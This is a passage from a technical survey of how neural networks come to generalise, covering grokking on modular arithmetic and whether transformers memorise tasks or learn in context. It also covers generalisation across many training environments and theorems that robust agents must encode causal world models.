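Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction in Bayesian terms, using the LLC instead of efficiency, so the generalising solution should have the lower LLC. To get exact formulas, they studied addition modulo $p$ in two-layer networks with $K$ hidden units, each of which squares its input.

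| Solution | LLC | With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, with the first layer fixed at its random starting weights | between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$ | about 2,800 to 27,000 |
| Generalising, with both layers trained | $K(3p-1)/2$ | about 81,000 |

These formulas don't allow a fair comparison of the two solutions, because the memorising formula leaves out the first layer's parameters. They give the generalising solution the higher LLC, whereas the theory requires it to have the lower one. The generalising formula also gives only a reference value for a typical solution of that kind, and Cullen and colleagues note that the LLC would be lower if the network effectively used fewer hidden units.

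The evidence for the ranking therefore comes from measurement. In networks of the size in the table, averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. The estimates used only training data, so they could in principle reveal the transition without a test set. Their absolute level is harder to interpret, because wider networks finished with higher LLCs even though every width generalised. Lakkapragada also mentions in a footnote a memorising network with a lower LLC than a generalising model of a different design.

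*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) fits a formula to the time networks took to generalise on modular arithmetic in 384 training configurations. Doubling the data made the transition about four times faster, doubling weight decay about 1.6 times and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula explained 73% of the variation, but it probably fails near the smallest workable datasets. It predicts that training on 25% of the possible examples instead of 30% should take about 50% longer, whereas the figures that Power and colleagues gave for permutations imply a five- to eightfold increase.

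Attempts to predict grokking from the relative speeds of memorisation and generalisation have had mixed results. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) predicts the model size at which grokking begins by comparing the time a network needs for each. When weight decay varied, only 19 of 42 settings yielded both a prediction and an observed size. The prediction added nothing detectable to what the modulus and the weight decay explained.

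### Learned features and grokking without weight decay

The circuit-efficiency account relies on weight decay, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues had none. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that doesn't need it. A network can fit its training data while its weights hardly move, in which case its output is approximately

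$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weights. This is a linear model built on features that the random starting weights happened to provide. Researchers call this stage lazy. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits the training examples without generalising. Later the features themselves change to match the task, in what researchers call the rich stage, and test loss falls.

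Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a target that depends on the square of one combination of $d$ inputs. A model with fixed features needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn it, while a network that learns features needs on the order of $d$. With 100 inputs, a few thousand examples could be too few for the lazy stage but enough for the rich one. They trained a two-layer network on such a task with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew.

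They could also control the delay. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant kept it lazy for longer and lengthened the delay, while a small constant removed the delay. The same adjustment eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is good evidence because the adjustment changes the suspected cause directly. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They related grokking to the size of the weights, which fits this explanation because large starting weights make a network lazier.

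The two accounts can fit together. Varma and colleagues don't explain why the general circuit is slow to learn, and the lazy stage is one possible reason. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the accounts mathematically. In its model, training quickly reaches the solution that fixed features allow, then drifts slowly towards one with learned features, passing through solutions that fit equally well. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. But feature learning can't explain every case, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, where the features never change.

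Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without regularisation, possibly because of rounding errors. Without weight decay, the logits can keep growing until these errors stop the network from learning. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues found that preventing the errors allowed networks to grok without regularisation.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking in modular arithmetic without weight decay, with weights that grew throughout, and presents this as evidence against both Nanda and Varma. The result does show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights. But efficiency is about how large the weights must be to produce a given logit, so total weight size can still grow if the logits grow too. Varma and colleagues had already called their explanation incomplete, and suggested that the implicit bias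 of gradient descent might favour efficient circuits as weight decay does.

Weight decay usually speeds up grokking. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds that more weight decay led to earlier grokking with the AdamW and Muon optimisers, but not clearly with Adam. Weight decay seems to matter less once a network has generalised. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing it from a network that had grokked a bracket task reduced accuracy by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay drives later compression and not generalisation. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment that begins after grokking can't show whether the network needed weight decay to generalise.

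### Grokking in larger models

Varma and colleagues expected efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic models too, but not to produce the same sudden jump. Arithmetic tables have one memorising solution that is learned quickly and one general solution that is learned slowly, with nothing in between. Language models use many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which develop at different speeds. They are also usually trained on most of their text only about once, so they have much less opportunity to memorise it through repetition.

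Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters. They report "local" grokking rather than a single jump across all tasks. The loss on a group of training texts levelled off, and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later, with a longer delay for harder material. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss had levelled off, the routes for different texts became more alike, which would fit a shift towards shared mechanisms.

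This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from arithmetic. Li, Fan and Zhou count a text as memorised when its loss is low and stable, but this can happen before the model has trained on the text, so a low loss may reflect generalisation. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group was bound to show a rise at about that point. The delay depends on how they matched those groups to training texts.

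Longer training doesn't reliably produce a general rule either. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with 10.6 million parameters that trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% accuracy on the kinds of problem in its training data, but got all 40 held-out problems combining 5 and 7 wrong. Those problems were left out systematically, whereas Power and colleagues left out entries from their tables at random.

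## Which in-context learning strategy a transformer adopts

A network that has grokked modular addition applies one rule to every input, but a language model can switch tasks depending on the prompt. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually give the French for it. If the examples are pairs of opposites, the same model will give an opposite instead. Its weights are identical in both cases, so it must be getting the task from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The algorithm learned in training is itself a way of learning from examples in the input.

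A transformer can use the examples in its prompt in more than one way. It could identify the task as one seen in training and apply what it learned then, or it could work out the answer from the examples alone. Both strategies work on familiar tasks, but only the second works reliably on new ones. To find out which strategy training produces, researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks for which they can calculate each strategy's predictions.

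### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

Linear regression is a popular test bed. Each task is a hidden list of numbers, $w$, and each example pairs an input $x$ with an output $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise. The transformer reads several examples that share the same $w$ and predicts the output for the next input. Before training, the experimenters draw $D$ values of $w$ from a bell curve and train only on those. They call $D$ the task diversity. The inputs and noise are fresh every time, so the network never sees the same sequence twice, but it sees each task many times.

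The memorising strategy assumes that $w$ is one of the $D$ training values. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat w_M = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d\,w_d,\qquad p_d \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_d\cdot x_i)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The general strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates $w$ without any list of training tasks:

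$$\hat w_G = (X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and outputs in the prompt and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose $w$ is a single number, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and there were only two training tasks, $w = 1.5$ and $w = -0.5$. A prompt from the first task has one example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 1.2$. The memorising strategy estimates $w$ as 1.49, which is almost exactly right, because −0.5 fits the example so badly. Ridge regression gives 0.96. A new task has $w = 0.8$, and its prompt has twenty examples, all with $x = 1$ and with outputs that average 0.8. Ridge regression gives 0.79, but the memorising strategy gives 1.5, and more examples won't bring it closer to 0.8. The new task comes from the same bell curve as the two training tasks, but it is outside the training distribution, which contains only those two.

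In 2023 Raventós and co-workers found that which strategy a transformer uses depends on the number of training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) recount in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising formula, while those trained on more than a critical number behaved like ridge regression. This is surprising because the memorising strategy is the best possible one for the training tasks, however many there are, so a network that uses ridge regression performs somewhat worse in training than it could.

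In the same year, Singh and co-workers found that the general strategy may not last. Their transformers learned to classify an item by finding a match earlier in the prompt and copying its label, which also works for items that were not in the training data. After long enough training, the transformers lost this ability.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for a single explanation for both findings. They trained small transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks in each of three settings, usually for 100,000 steps.

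| Setting | What the network reads | Memorising strategy | General strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | balls drawn from one urn, which has its own mix of types | work out which training urn it is | count each type so far and add one |
| Linear regression | inputs and outputs that share one $w$ | average the training values that fit | ridge regression |
| Classification | noisy items with labels, then a noisy copy of one item without its label | recall the item's label from training | copy the label of the closest match in the prompt |

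In the first two settings, both strategies are Bayesian and differ only in their prior over tasks. The memorising predictor, $M$, divides its prior equally among the $D$ training tasks, while the generalising predictor, $G$, uses the whole distribution those tasks came from. The classification strategies are analogous, with labelled items in place of tasks.

After a short initial period, the transformers' predictions were close to $M$, close to $G$ or between the two. Transformers trained on few tasks soon resembled $M$, and those trained on many tasks stayed near $G$. Those trained on a moderate number of tasks first came close to $G$ and later moved to $M$. Both of the 2023 findings therefore appeared in all three settings.

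To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as Bayesian model selection with $M$ and $G$ as the two models. After $N$ training steps, the log of the posterior odds in favour of $M$ is

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The first term is the accumulated evidence for $M$. $\Delta L$ is how much lower $M$'s average loss on the training tasks is than $G$'s. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain that much evidence, on average, from every sequence, but networks gain less and less from extra training, so the formula multiplies $\Delta L$ by $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$.

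The second term is a prior in favour of the simpler strategy. It stands for $\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})$, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for the predictors $M$ and $G$. $M$'s program must include all the training tasks, so it is usually longer. The transformer's output should then be a mixture of the two predictions, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on $M$.

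For illustration, take $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, a loss gap of 0.1 and a complexity term of 50. The two terms are equal when $0.1\sqrt{N} = 50$, which gives $N$ = 250,000.

| Training steps | Loss term | Log-odds for memorising | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −40 | practically 0 |
| 200,000 | 44.7 | −5.3 | 0.5% |
| 225,000 | 47.4 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 250,000 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
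| 275,000 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 54.8 | 4.8 | 99% |

Doubling the complexity term moves the switch to a million steps, four times as many, and so does halving the loss gap. In general, the switch comes at

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Adding training tasks delays the switch in two ways. $M$ has more to store, and its advantage shrinks because a large set of training values closely approximates the bell curve. With enough tasks, the switch may take far more training than anyone does, and the network will then appear to have crossed a threshold and settled on $G$.

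Raventós and colleagues described the general strategy as non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the prior. If the prior favours simpler strategies, a Bayesian learner can reasonably prefer $G$ until it has enough evidence for $M$.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the two predictors and their losses directly, and estimated $K$ by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, for 72 combinations of setting, prompt length, task size and network width, each with 11 training runs. They used 80% of the results to fit the formula and the rest to check it.

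The formula's predictions matched the transformers' very closely. The mean $R^2$ was 0.97 in linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in balls and urns. These figures may overstate how well the formula fits, because any mixture of $M$ and $G$ fits well where the two make similar predictions. A better test compares the calculated weight on $M$ with how close the transformers were to $M$ relative to $G$, a measure the fitting did not use directly. The correlation between them was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings.

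The formula also implied that the time before a switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. Testing this took 2 million training steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. The time did grow faster, but the last two switches did not happen when predicted because the networks were moving towards memorising too slowly.

The work is limited to settings where two predictors were enough to describe the transformers, while other tasks need four. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted and checked the formula on sequences from the training tasks, so the close fit doesn't show that the formula works on new tasks, where the choice of strategy matters most.

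The length of a compressed program is also a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to compute. In three classification experiments, the transformers memorised small sets of items, but the compressed programs for $M$ and $G$ were about equally long, so the formula did not predict this. Wurgaft and colleagues restored the fit by multiplying the length of $G$'s code by five in those experiments, which adds a parameter chosen after seeing the results. Wider networks also memorised more, which the formula accommodates with a smaller $\beta$. The formula describes these differences between networks well, but only after someone has trained the networks and fitted the parameters.

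Carroll and co-workers had reached a similar view of linear regression earlier in 2025, using singular learning theory. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the Carroll formula for the odds has much the same form as their own but doesn't allow for the declining value of extra training. Carroll and co-workers use a measure of complexity that depends on the architecture, which is an advantage in principle because a rule can be simple for one network and complicated for another. However, they could not estimate it for the two ideal predictors, so their comparison with experiments is only qualitative. The two approaches can also imply different timings. In Watanabe's free energy formula, doubling the complexity gap slightly more than doubles the sample size at which the preferred solution changes, whereas in the example above it quadruples the training time.

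### A race between circuits and a limit on storage

Researchers dispute whether a transformer trained on very many tasks would eventually memorise them. Raventós and co-workers claimed that, above their threshold, more training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers got closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor $M$ over 100,000 steps, but approached $M$ faster. This doesn't quite refute the claim, because the distance to ridge regression was still falling. It makes a later switch to $M$ more likely, but nobody trained those networks long enough to see whether one happens.

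*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence for two thresholds with different causes. Each task is a Markov chain with ten states, in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence from one of $K$ training chains and predicts the next state. It first predicts from how often each state has appeared so far, and later learns to use pairs of consecutive states, either by generalising or by memorising.

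The two strategies use different circuits. The general circuit is called an induction head. Its first attention layer marks each position with the state that came before it, and its second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and identifies which states followed them. The memorising circuit encodes every pair of neighbouring states and averages the encodings into a vector that identifies the chain. A later layer uses the vector to look up that chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

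With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers memorised the chains without ever forming an induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. The circuit that develops faster receives more of the gradient, and the other stops developing. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed, and each network either formed the induction head early or did not form it during the experiment.

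They tested this explanation by changing the learning speeds. Slowing learning in the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by supplying the chain's identity to a later layer raised it tenfold. The first result is hard for a purely Bayesian account to explain, because the intervention did not change the data, the architecture or either strategy's loss. The prior could include learning speed, but it would then no longer depend only on program length.

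Between the two thresholds, the transformers generalised first and memorised later. The delay before memorisation grew steeply with the number of chains, and the curve that Gibson and colleagues fitted to it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Their extrapolation of the share of chains that a network memorises reaches zero at about 5,000. They think the network generalises indefinitely above the upper threshold because it has no room to store the chains. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that looks up the probabilities cut the limit by a factor of ten.

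No experiment can show directly that a network will never memorise, so the upper threshold remains a hypothesis. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also allows an infinite delay, but there the reason is that $M$'s loss advantage disappears. Both explanations could be true. If storage is the limit, larger networks should memorise more tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw this when they widened their networks.

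### Prompts from unseen tasks

Comparing a transformer's predictions with those of $M$ and $G$ can be misleading, because different assumptions about the task can lead to the same prediction. Suppose $w$ consists of two numbers and the examples show only that they add up to about 1. One Bayesian posterior might centre on (0.5, 0.5), while another might be split between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both give an average difference of zero between the two numbers, even though they put their probability on different values.

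Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, estimate the distribution over tasks that a transformer's predictions imply. They generate many continuations of a prompt by sampling from the transformer's own predictions, then fit a regression to each completed sequence. The spread of the fitted values shows which tasks are plausible under the transformer's predictions. Starting from an empty prompt gives the transformer's implied prior.

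By this measure, too, transformers moved from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew. With a moderate number of tasks, such as 32 in linear regression, they approached the general strategy and later moved away from it. Aswadi and colleagues found the same pattern with urns and Markov chains.

A regression network trained on only eight tasks had an implied prior that matched those tasks, and on prompts from them its implied posterior matched $M$. On a prompt from an unseen task, the implied posterior matched neither $M$ nor $G$. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network does something else on unfamiliar tasks or whether their method fails there, which could happen because the method requires the order of the examples to stop mattering in the long run. If the network does do something else, it would resemble those of Li and colleagues' bracket networks that followed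 a third rule on the excluded strings.

In all three studies, the unseen tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. With enough examples, ridge regression works even for values of $w$ far outside the bell curve, because the examples eventually outweigh its prior, but a transformer that imitates it on typical values might not work there.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

An in-context strategy can itself include model selection. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained transformers on permutations of 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15. Half the time the permutation was a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round after 15. Otherwise it could be any permutation. The network saw some input-output pairs and predicted the next output, so it needed to judge which kind of permutation had produced them.

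There are only 16 rotations but about 20 trillion one-to-one matchings. By the same reasoning as MacKay's comparison of number sequences, two examples that fit a single rotation give the rotation class a probability of 93.8%, and three give it 99.5%. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to follow these probabilities closely. Dalal and colleagues found that the uncertainty in its predictions differed from the ideal by an average of 0.12 bits. For a network with 25 million parameters, the average difference was 0.008 bits.

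The results were very different when they reshuffled the meaning of the symbols in every sequence. For rotations, they started each sequence with a key that gave the new order.

| Functions to recognise | Error with fixed symbols | Error with reshuffled symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, $x + c$ | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Multiplication, $cx$ | 0.03 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Swaps, where each symbol exchanges places with another | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |
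| Swaps against cycles of three | 0.077 bits | 0.076 bits |
| Straight lines, $ax + b$ | 1.11 bits | — |

Recognising a swap only requires checking whether an earlier example reappears in reverse. Attention does this easily, and the check doesn't depend on what the symbols mean. Recognising a rotation requires arithmetic. With reshuffled symbols, even a model with 316 million parameters had an error of 1.17 bits. A network trained only to read the key was right every time, but one that had to read the key and then add a number was right only 18.6% of the time.

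The ideal Bayesian probabilities don't change when the symbols do, so a Bayesian account alone would not predict these failures. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training can produce both of the strategies their formula compares, but Dalal and colleagues' networks apparently never learned the strategy that would have scored best. Better training might have helped with straight lines, since Dalal and colleagues didn't try introducing harder cases gradually, which had sped up learning for rotations.

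Their successful networks also chose only between kinds of function they had been trained on, and would have seen all 16 rotations in training. Dalal and colleagues gave the swap task to several general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, without training them on it. The models' predictions became more certain as evidence accumulated, but their errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits. Part of that gap may come from the rougher measurement Dalal and colleagues had to use.

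### Why grokking happens in the opposite order

In the in-context experiments with a moderate number of tasks, the network learns the simpler general strategy first and memorises later, the reverse of the order in grokking. The final strategies differ because of the training loss. In grokking, both solutions have practically the same loss, so the simpler one stays preferable however long training lasts. In the in-context experiments, memorising gives a lower loss because a network that knows the possible tasks can identify the right one from fewer examples. This advantage accumulates until it outweighs the extra complexity, much as the better-fitting hexagon overtook the simpler pentagon when Chen and colleagues added data.

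Loss and complexity do not explain why grokking begins with memorisation. If $\Delta L$ is zero, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula favours the general solution from the first step, but arithmetic networks memorise first because they learn to do that faster. For in-context learning with many tasks, networks learn the general strategy faster. Gibson and colleagues' induction head formed before the network could memorise a few hundred chains. With fewer than 94 chains, memorising was faster, as in grokking, but the network did not go on to generalise, because the general strategy had a higher training loss.

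The two kinds of memorising also perform differently on new inputs. An arithmetic network that has stored its training examples fails on new draws from the training distribution. An in-context memoriser has stored tasks, so it does very well on new sequences from those tasks, and an ordinary held-out test would show it improving even as it got worse at unfamiliar tasks. Stopping training early would prevent an arithmetic network from learning the general rule, but it could preserve the general strategy in a transformer that learns in context.

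## What training on many environments selects for

In the in-context experiments, transformers trained on more tasks were more likely to solve new tasks instead of recalling old ones. Training on more environments may have a similar effect on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models that use tools.

Suppose a network has to sort coloured, handwritten digits into two groups. The shape of a digit predicts its label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another. Colour is right more often in both, so a network that can use only one of the two features will do better with colour. If we add a third, equally large environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, the average for colour falls to 60% and shape becomes the better choice.

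If the network can tell the environments apart, it could still rely on colour and reverse its answers in the third one, which would make it right 87% of the time overall. But it would have to store that exception, and if a thousand environments each linked colour to the label differently, it might need to store hundreds. The shape rule would be no more complicated than before. Varma and colleagues make a similar argument about grokking, except that memorisation becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, rather than the number of environments.

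Neither effect guarantees a general rule. The network with the exception scores better in training than the one that uses shape, and a large enough network may have room for all the exceptions. The shortcut also has to fail in some of the extra environments. In a thousand mazes with the cheese always in the same corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same behaviour.

### Procgen and the number of levels

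An agent trained and tested on the same few game levels can score highly by memorising them. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game, then tested them on the full range of levels.

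| Training levels | Gap between training levels and new ones |
|---|---|
| Smallest sets, from 100 | large in almost every game |
| 500 | still large in most games, though agents were starting to generalise |
| Up to 10,000, depending on the game | closed |

In some games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents also played the training levels badly.

Past a certain point, adding levels often raised the score on the training levels too. This is unusual, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide range of levels acts as a curriculum, so what an agent learns on some levels helps it on others. If so, a general strategy can score higher than memorisation even on the training levels.

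They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### AdA and learning during the test

Procgen tests whether an agent can play a new level immediately. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a team at DeepMind, describes an agent, AdA, that can also improve by trial and error during the test. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world where objects combine according to rules that change from task to task. For example, a yellow sphere might turn into a purple cube when it comes near a black one. The agent often can't see the rules and has to discover them by experiment. It gets several trials at each task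 and remembers the earlier ones. Its weights don't change, so its improvement across trials is a form of in-context learning.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the training generator and on 30 designed by hand. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. One task that people could solve but AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in the training world.

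Agents trained on a more varied pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was larger for the bigger of two models. The 200 million tasks were less varied than they may sound, because they came from combining only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The main version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps with at least 75 steps per trial, or at most 1.3 billion trials, so it can't have stored solutions to most of the 25 billion tasks in its pool.

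But variety alone wasn't enough. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than those trained on tasks that an automatic curriculum picked for their suitable difficulty. Agents with an older type of memory, which lacked the attention mechanism of transformers, failed to adapt.

### Language models trained in many environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how the variety of training environments affects small language models. They built 400 environments, each a program that generates one kind of reasoning problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on the test environments when they had trained on more environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so more data of the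 same kind would not have had this effect.

The 50 test environments were selected at random from the same 400, so they were new draws from one distribution of environments. Zeng and colleagues also used standard tests of mathematics, coding and logic. Training on all 400 environments raised one model's average score on these tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training added only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computing power. The variety of environments may not explain the whole difference, because their method also adjusts problem difficulty as the model improves.

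These problems need only a single answer, while an agent has to take a series of actions and respond to the results. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each language-model agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The two models they used had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

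| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the others | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
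| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

What the agents learned carried over well within an environment. Training the larger model on easy shopping tasks in WebShop raised its score on hard ones by 60 points. Gains across environments were small, and some scores fell. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. This may be partly because BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step and WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues report that training on a mixture of environments gave consistently strong results overall. That is encouraging, but strong results across those environments don't show how an agent would do in a new one.

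There is also evidence that training in just one environment can help in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how environments respond to an agent's actions, using only data from a computer terminal. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on tool calls. The paper attributes this to general knowledge about how environments work. But the gains began within ten training steps, so the model may already have had much of that knowledge from its earlier, much more varied training.

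*From Word to World* (2025) found that mixing environments usually improved predictions of this kind. The mixtures included as much data from each environment as the single-environment training did, so they had more data in total. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from variety.

### Why robust agents must encode a causal model

Two theorems concern what an agent must have learned about its environment if it copes with a wide range of conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the first in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it contains more than correlations. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't cause one, and an agent that knows the needle was forced should ignore it.

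The theorem is about changes of this sort, called shifts. For each shift $\sigma$, the agent has a policy $\pi_\sigma$, which is its way of choosing what to do. Its regret is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible policy $\pi^*_\sigma$. The requirement is that

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\le\delta$$

for every shift in a large set, where $U$ is the score. If $\delta$ is zero, the agent's choices determine the exact causal model of everything that affects the score. If $\delta$ is small, they determine an approximate one, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$. Some weak causal links may then be impossible to recover.

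The proof works by finding the points where the agent's decision changes. For example, an inspector guesses whether each machine from a factory is faulty and gets one point for every right guess. The factory's fault rate is $p$, and a saboteur then breaks each machine with probability $q$, which the inspector knows. The share of faulty machines is therefore $q+(1-q)p$. A perfect inspector guesses "sound" while this share is below one half and "faulty" when it is above. If the guess changes at $q=0.375$, the fault rate must be 0.2, so you can work out the fault rate from the guesses alone. An inspector who may average up to 0.04 points per guess less than a perfect one might not switch until $q=0.4$, which would suggest a fault rate of 0.167.

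The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must do well under shifts to every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of shifts. Its decision must not affect the environment, which rules out most video games, though Richens and Everitt expect the result could be extended. The agent must also know which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that didn't know would need at least the same knowledge of the environment. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments because in a few finely balanced ones, a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

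### Many goals in one environment

"World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it for an estimate of the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another given state. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps to achieve in order. On every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

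$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. For instance, the goal could be for an action to work either at most 30 times in the next 100 attempts or more than 30 times. The agent has to commit to one option, and its choice indicates which outcome it treats as more likely.

With $P=0.5$, an agent that handles goals of 51 steps perfectly must encode the probability to within 0.1. The bound tightens to 0.01 when the goals have 5,001 steps. It can be too loose to cover rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, the permitted error at 51 steps is 0.02, which is larger than $P$ itself, so the agent may know nothing about the event. An agent that optimises only its next action needs no world model at all, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may carry no information about these probabilities.

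Experiments tested the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

This theorem allows actions to affect the environment, but it assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible, that its rules don't change, and that the agent doesn't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments with hidden information and to agents that make random choices, though the models recovered from those agents are less accurate.

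An agent could meet the requirements of the 2025 theorem and still fail as soon as the rules of its environment changed. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

Both theorems assume an agent that already does well, so they don't show that training on many environments will produce one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent has an incentive to learn a causal model but can't do so if the training data are compatible with several. The theorems also don't show which learned algorithm the agent uses. A huge table with the right action for every situation and goal would also count as containing a world model, because you could calculate the probabilities from it.

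### Choosing between trained models

Even if training produces a network that works in new environments, developers may not keep it. They usually choose between networks by validation score, which measures performance on held-out data from the training environments. In the coloured-digits example, when the first two environments are used for training, a network that uses colour scores 85% in validation and one that uses shape scores 75%. The developer keeps the network that uses colour, which is right 10% of the time in the third environment.

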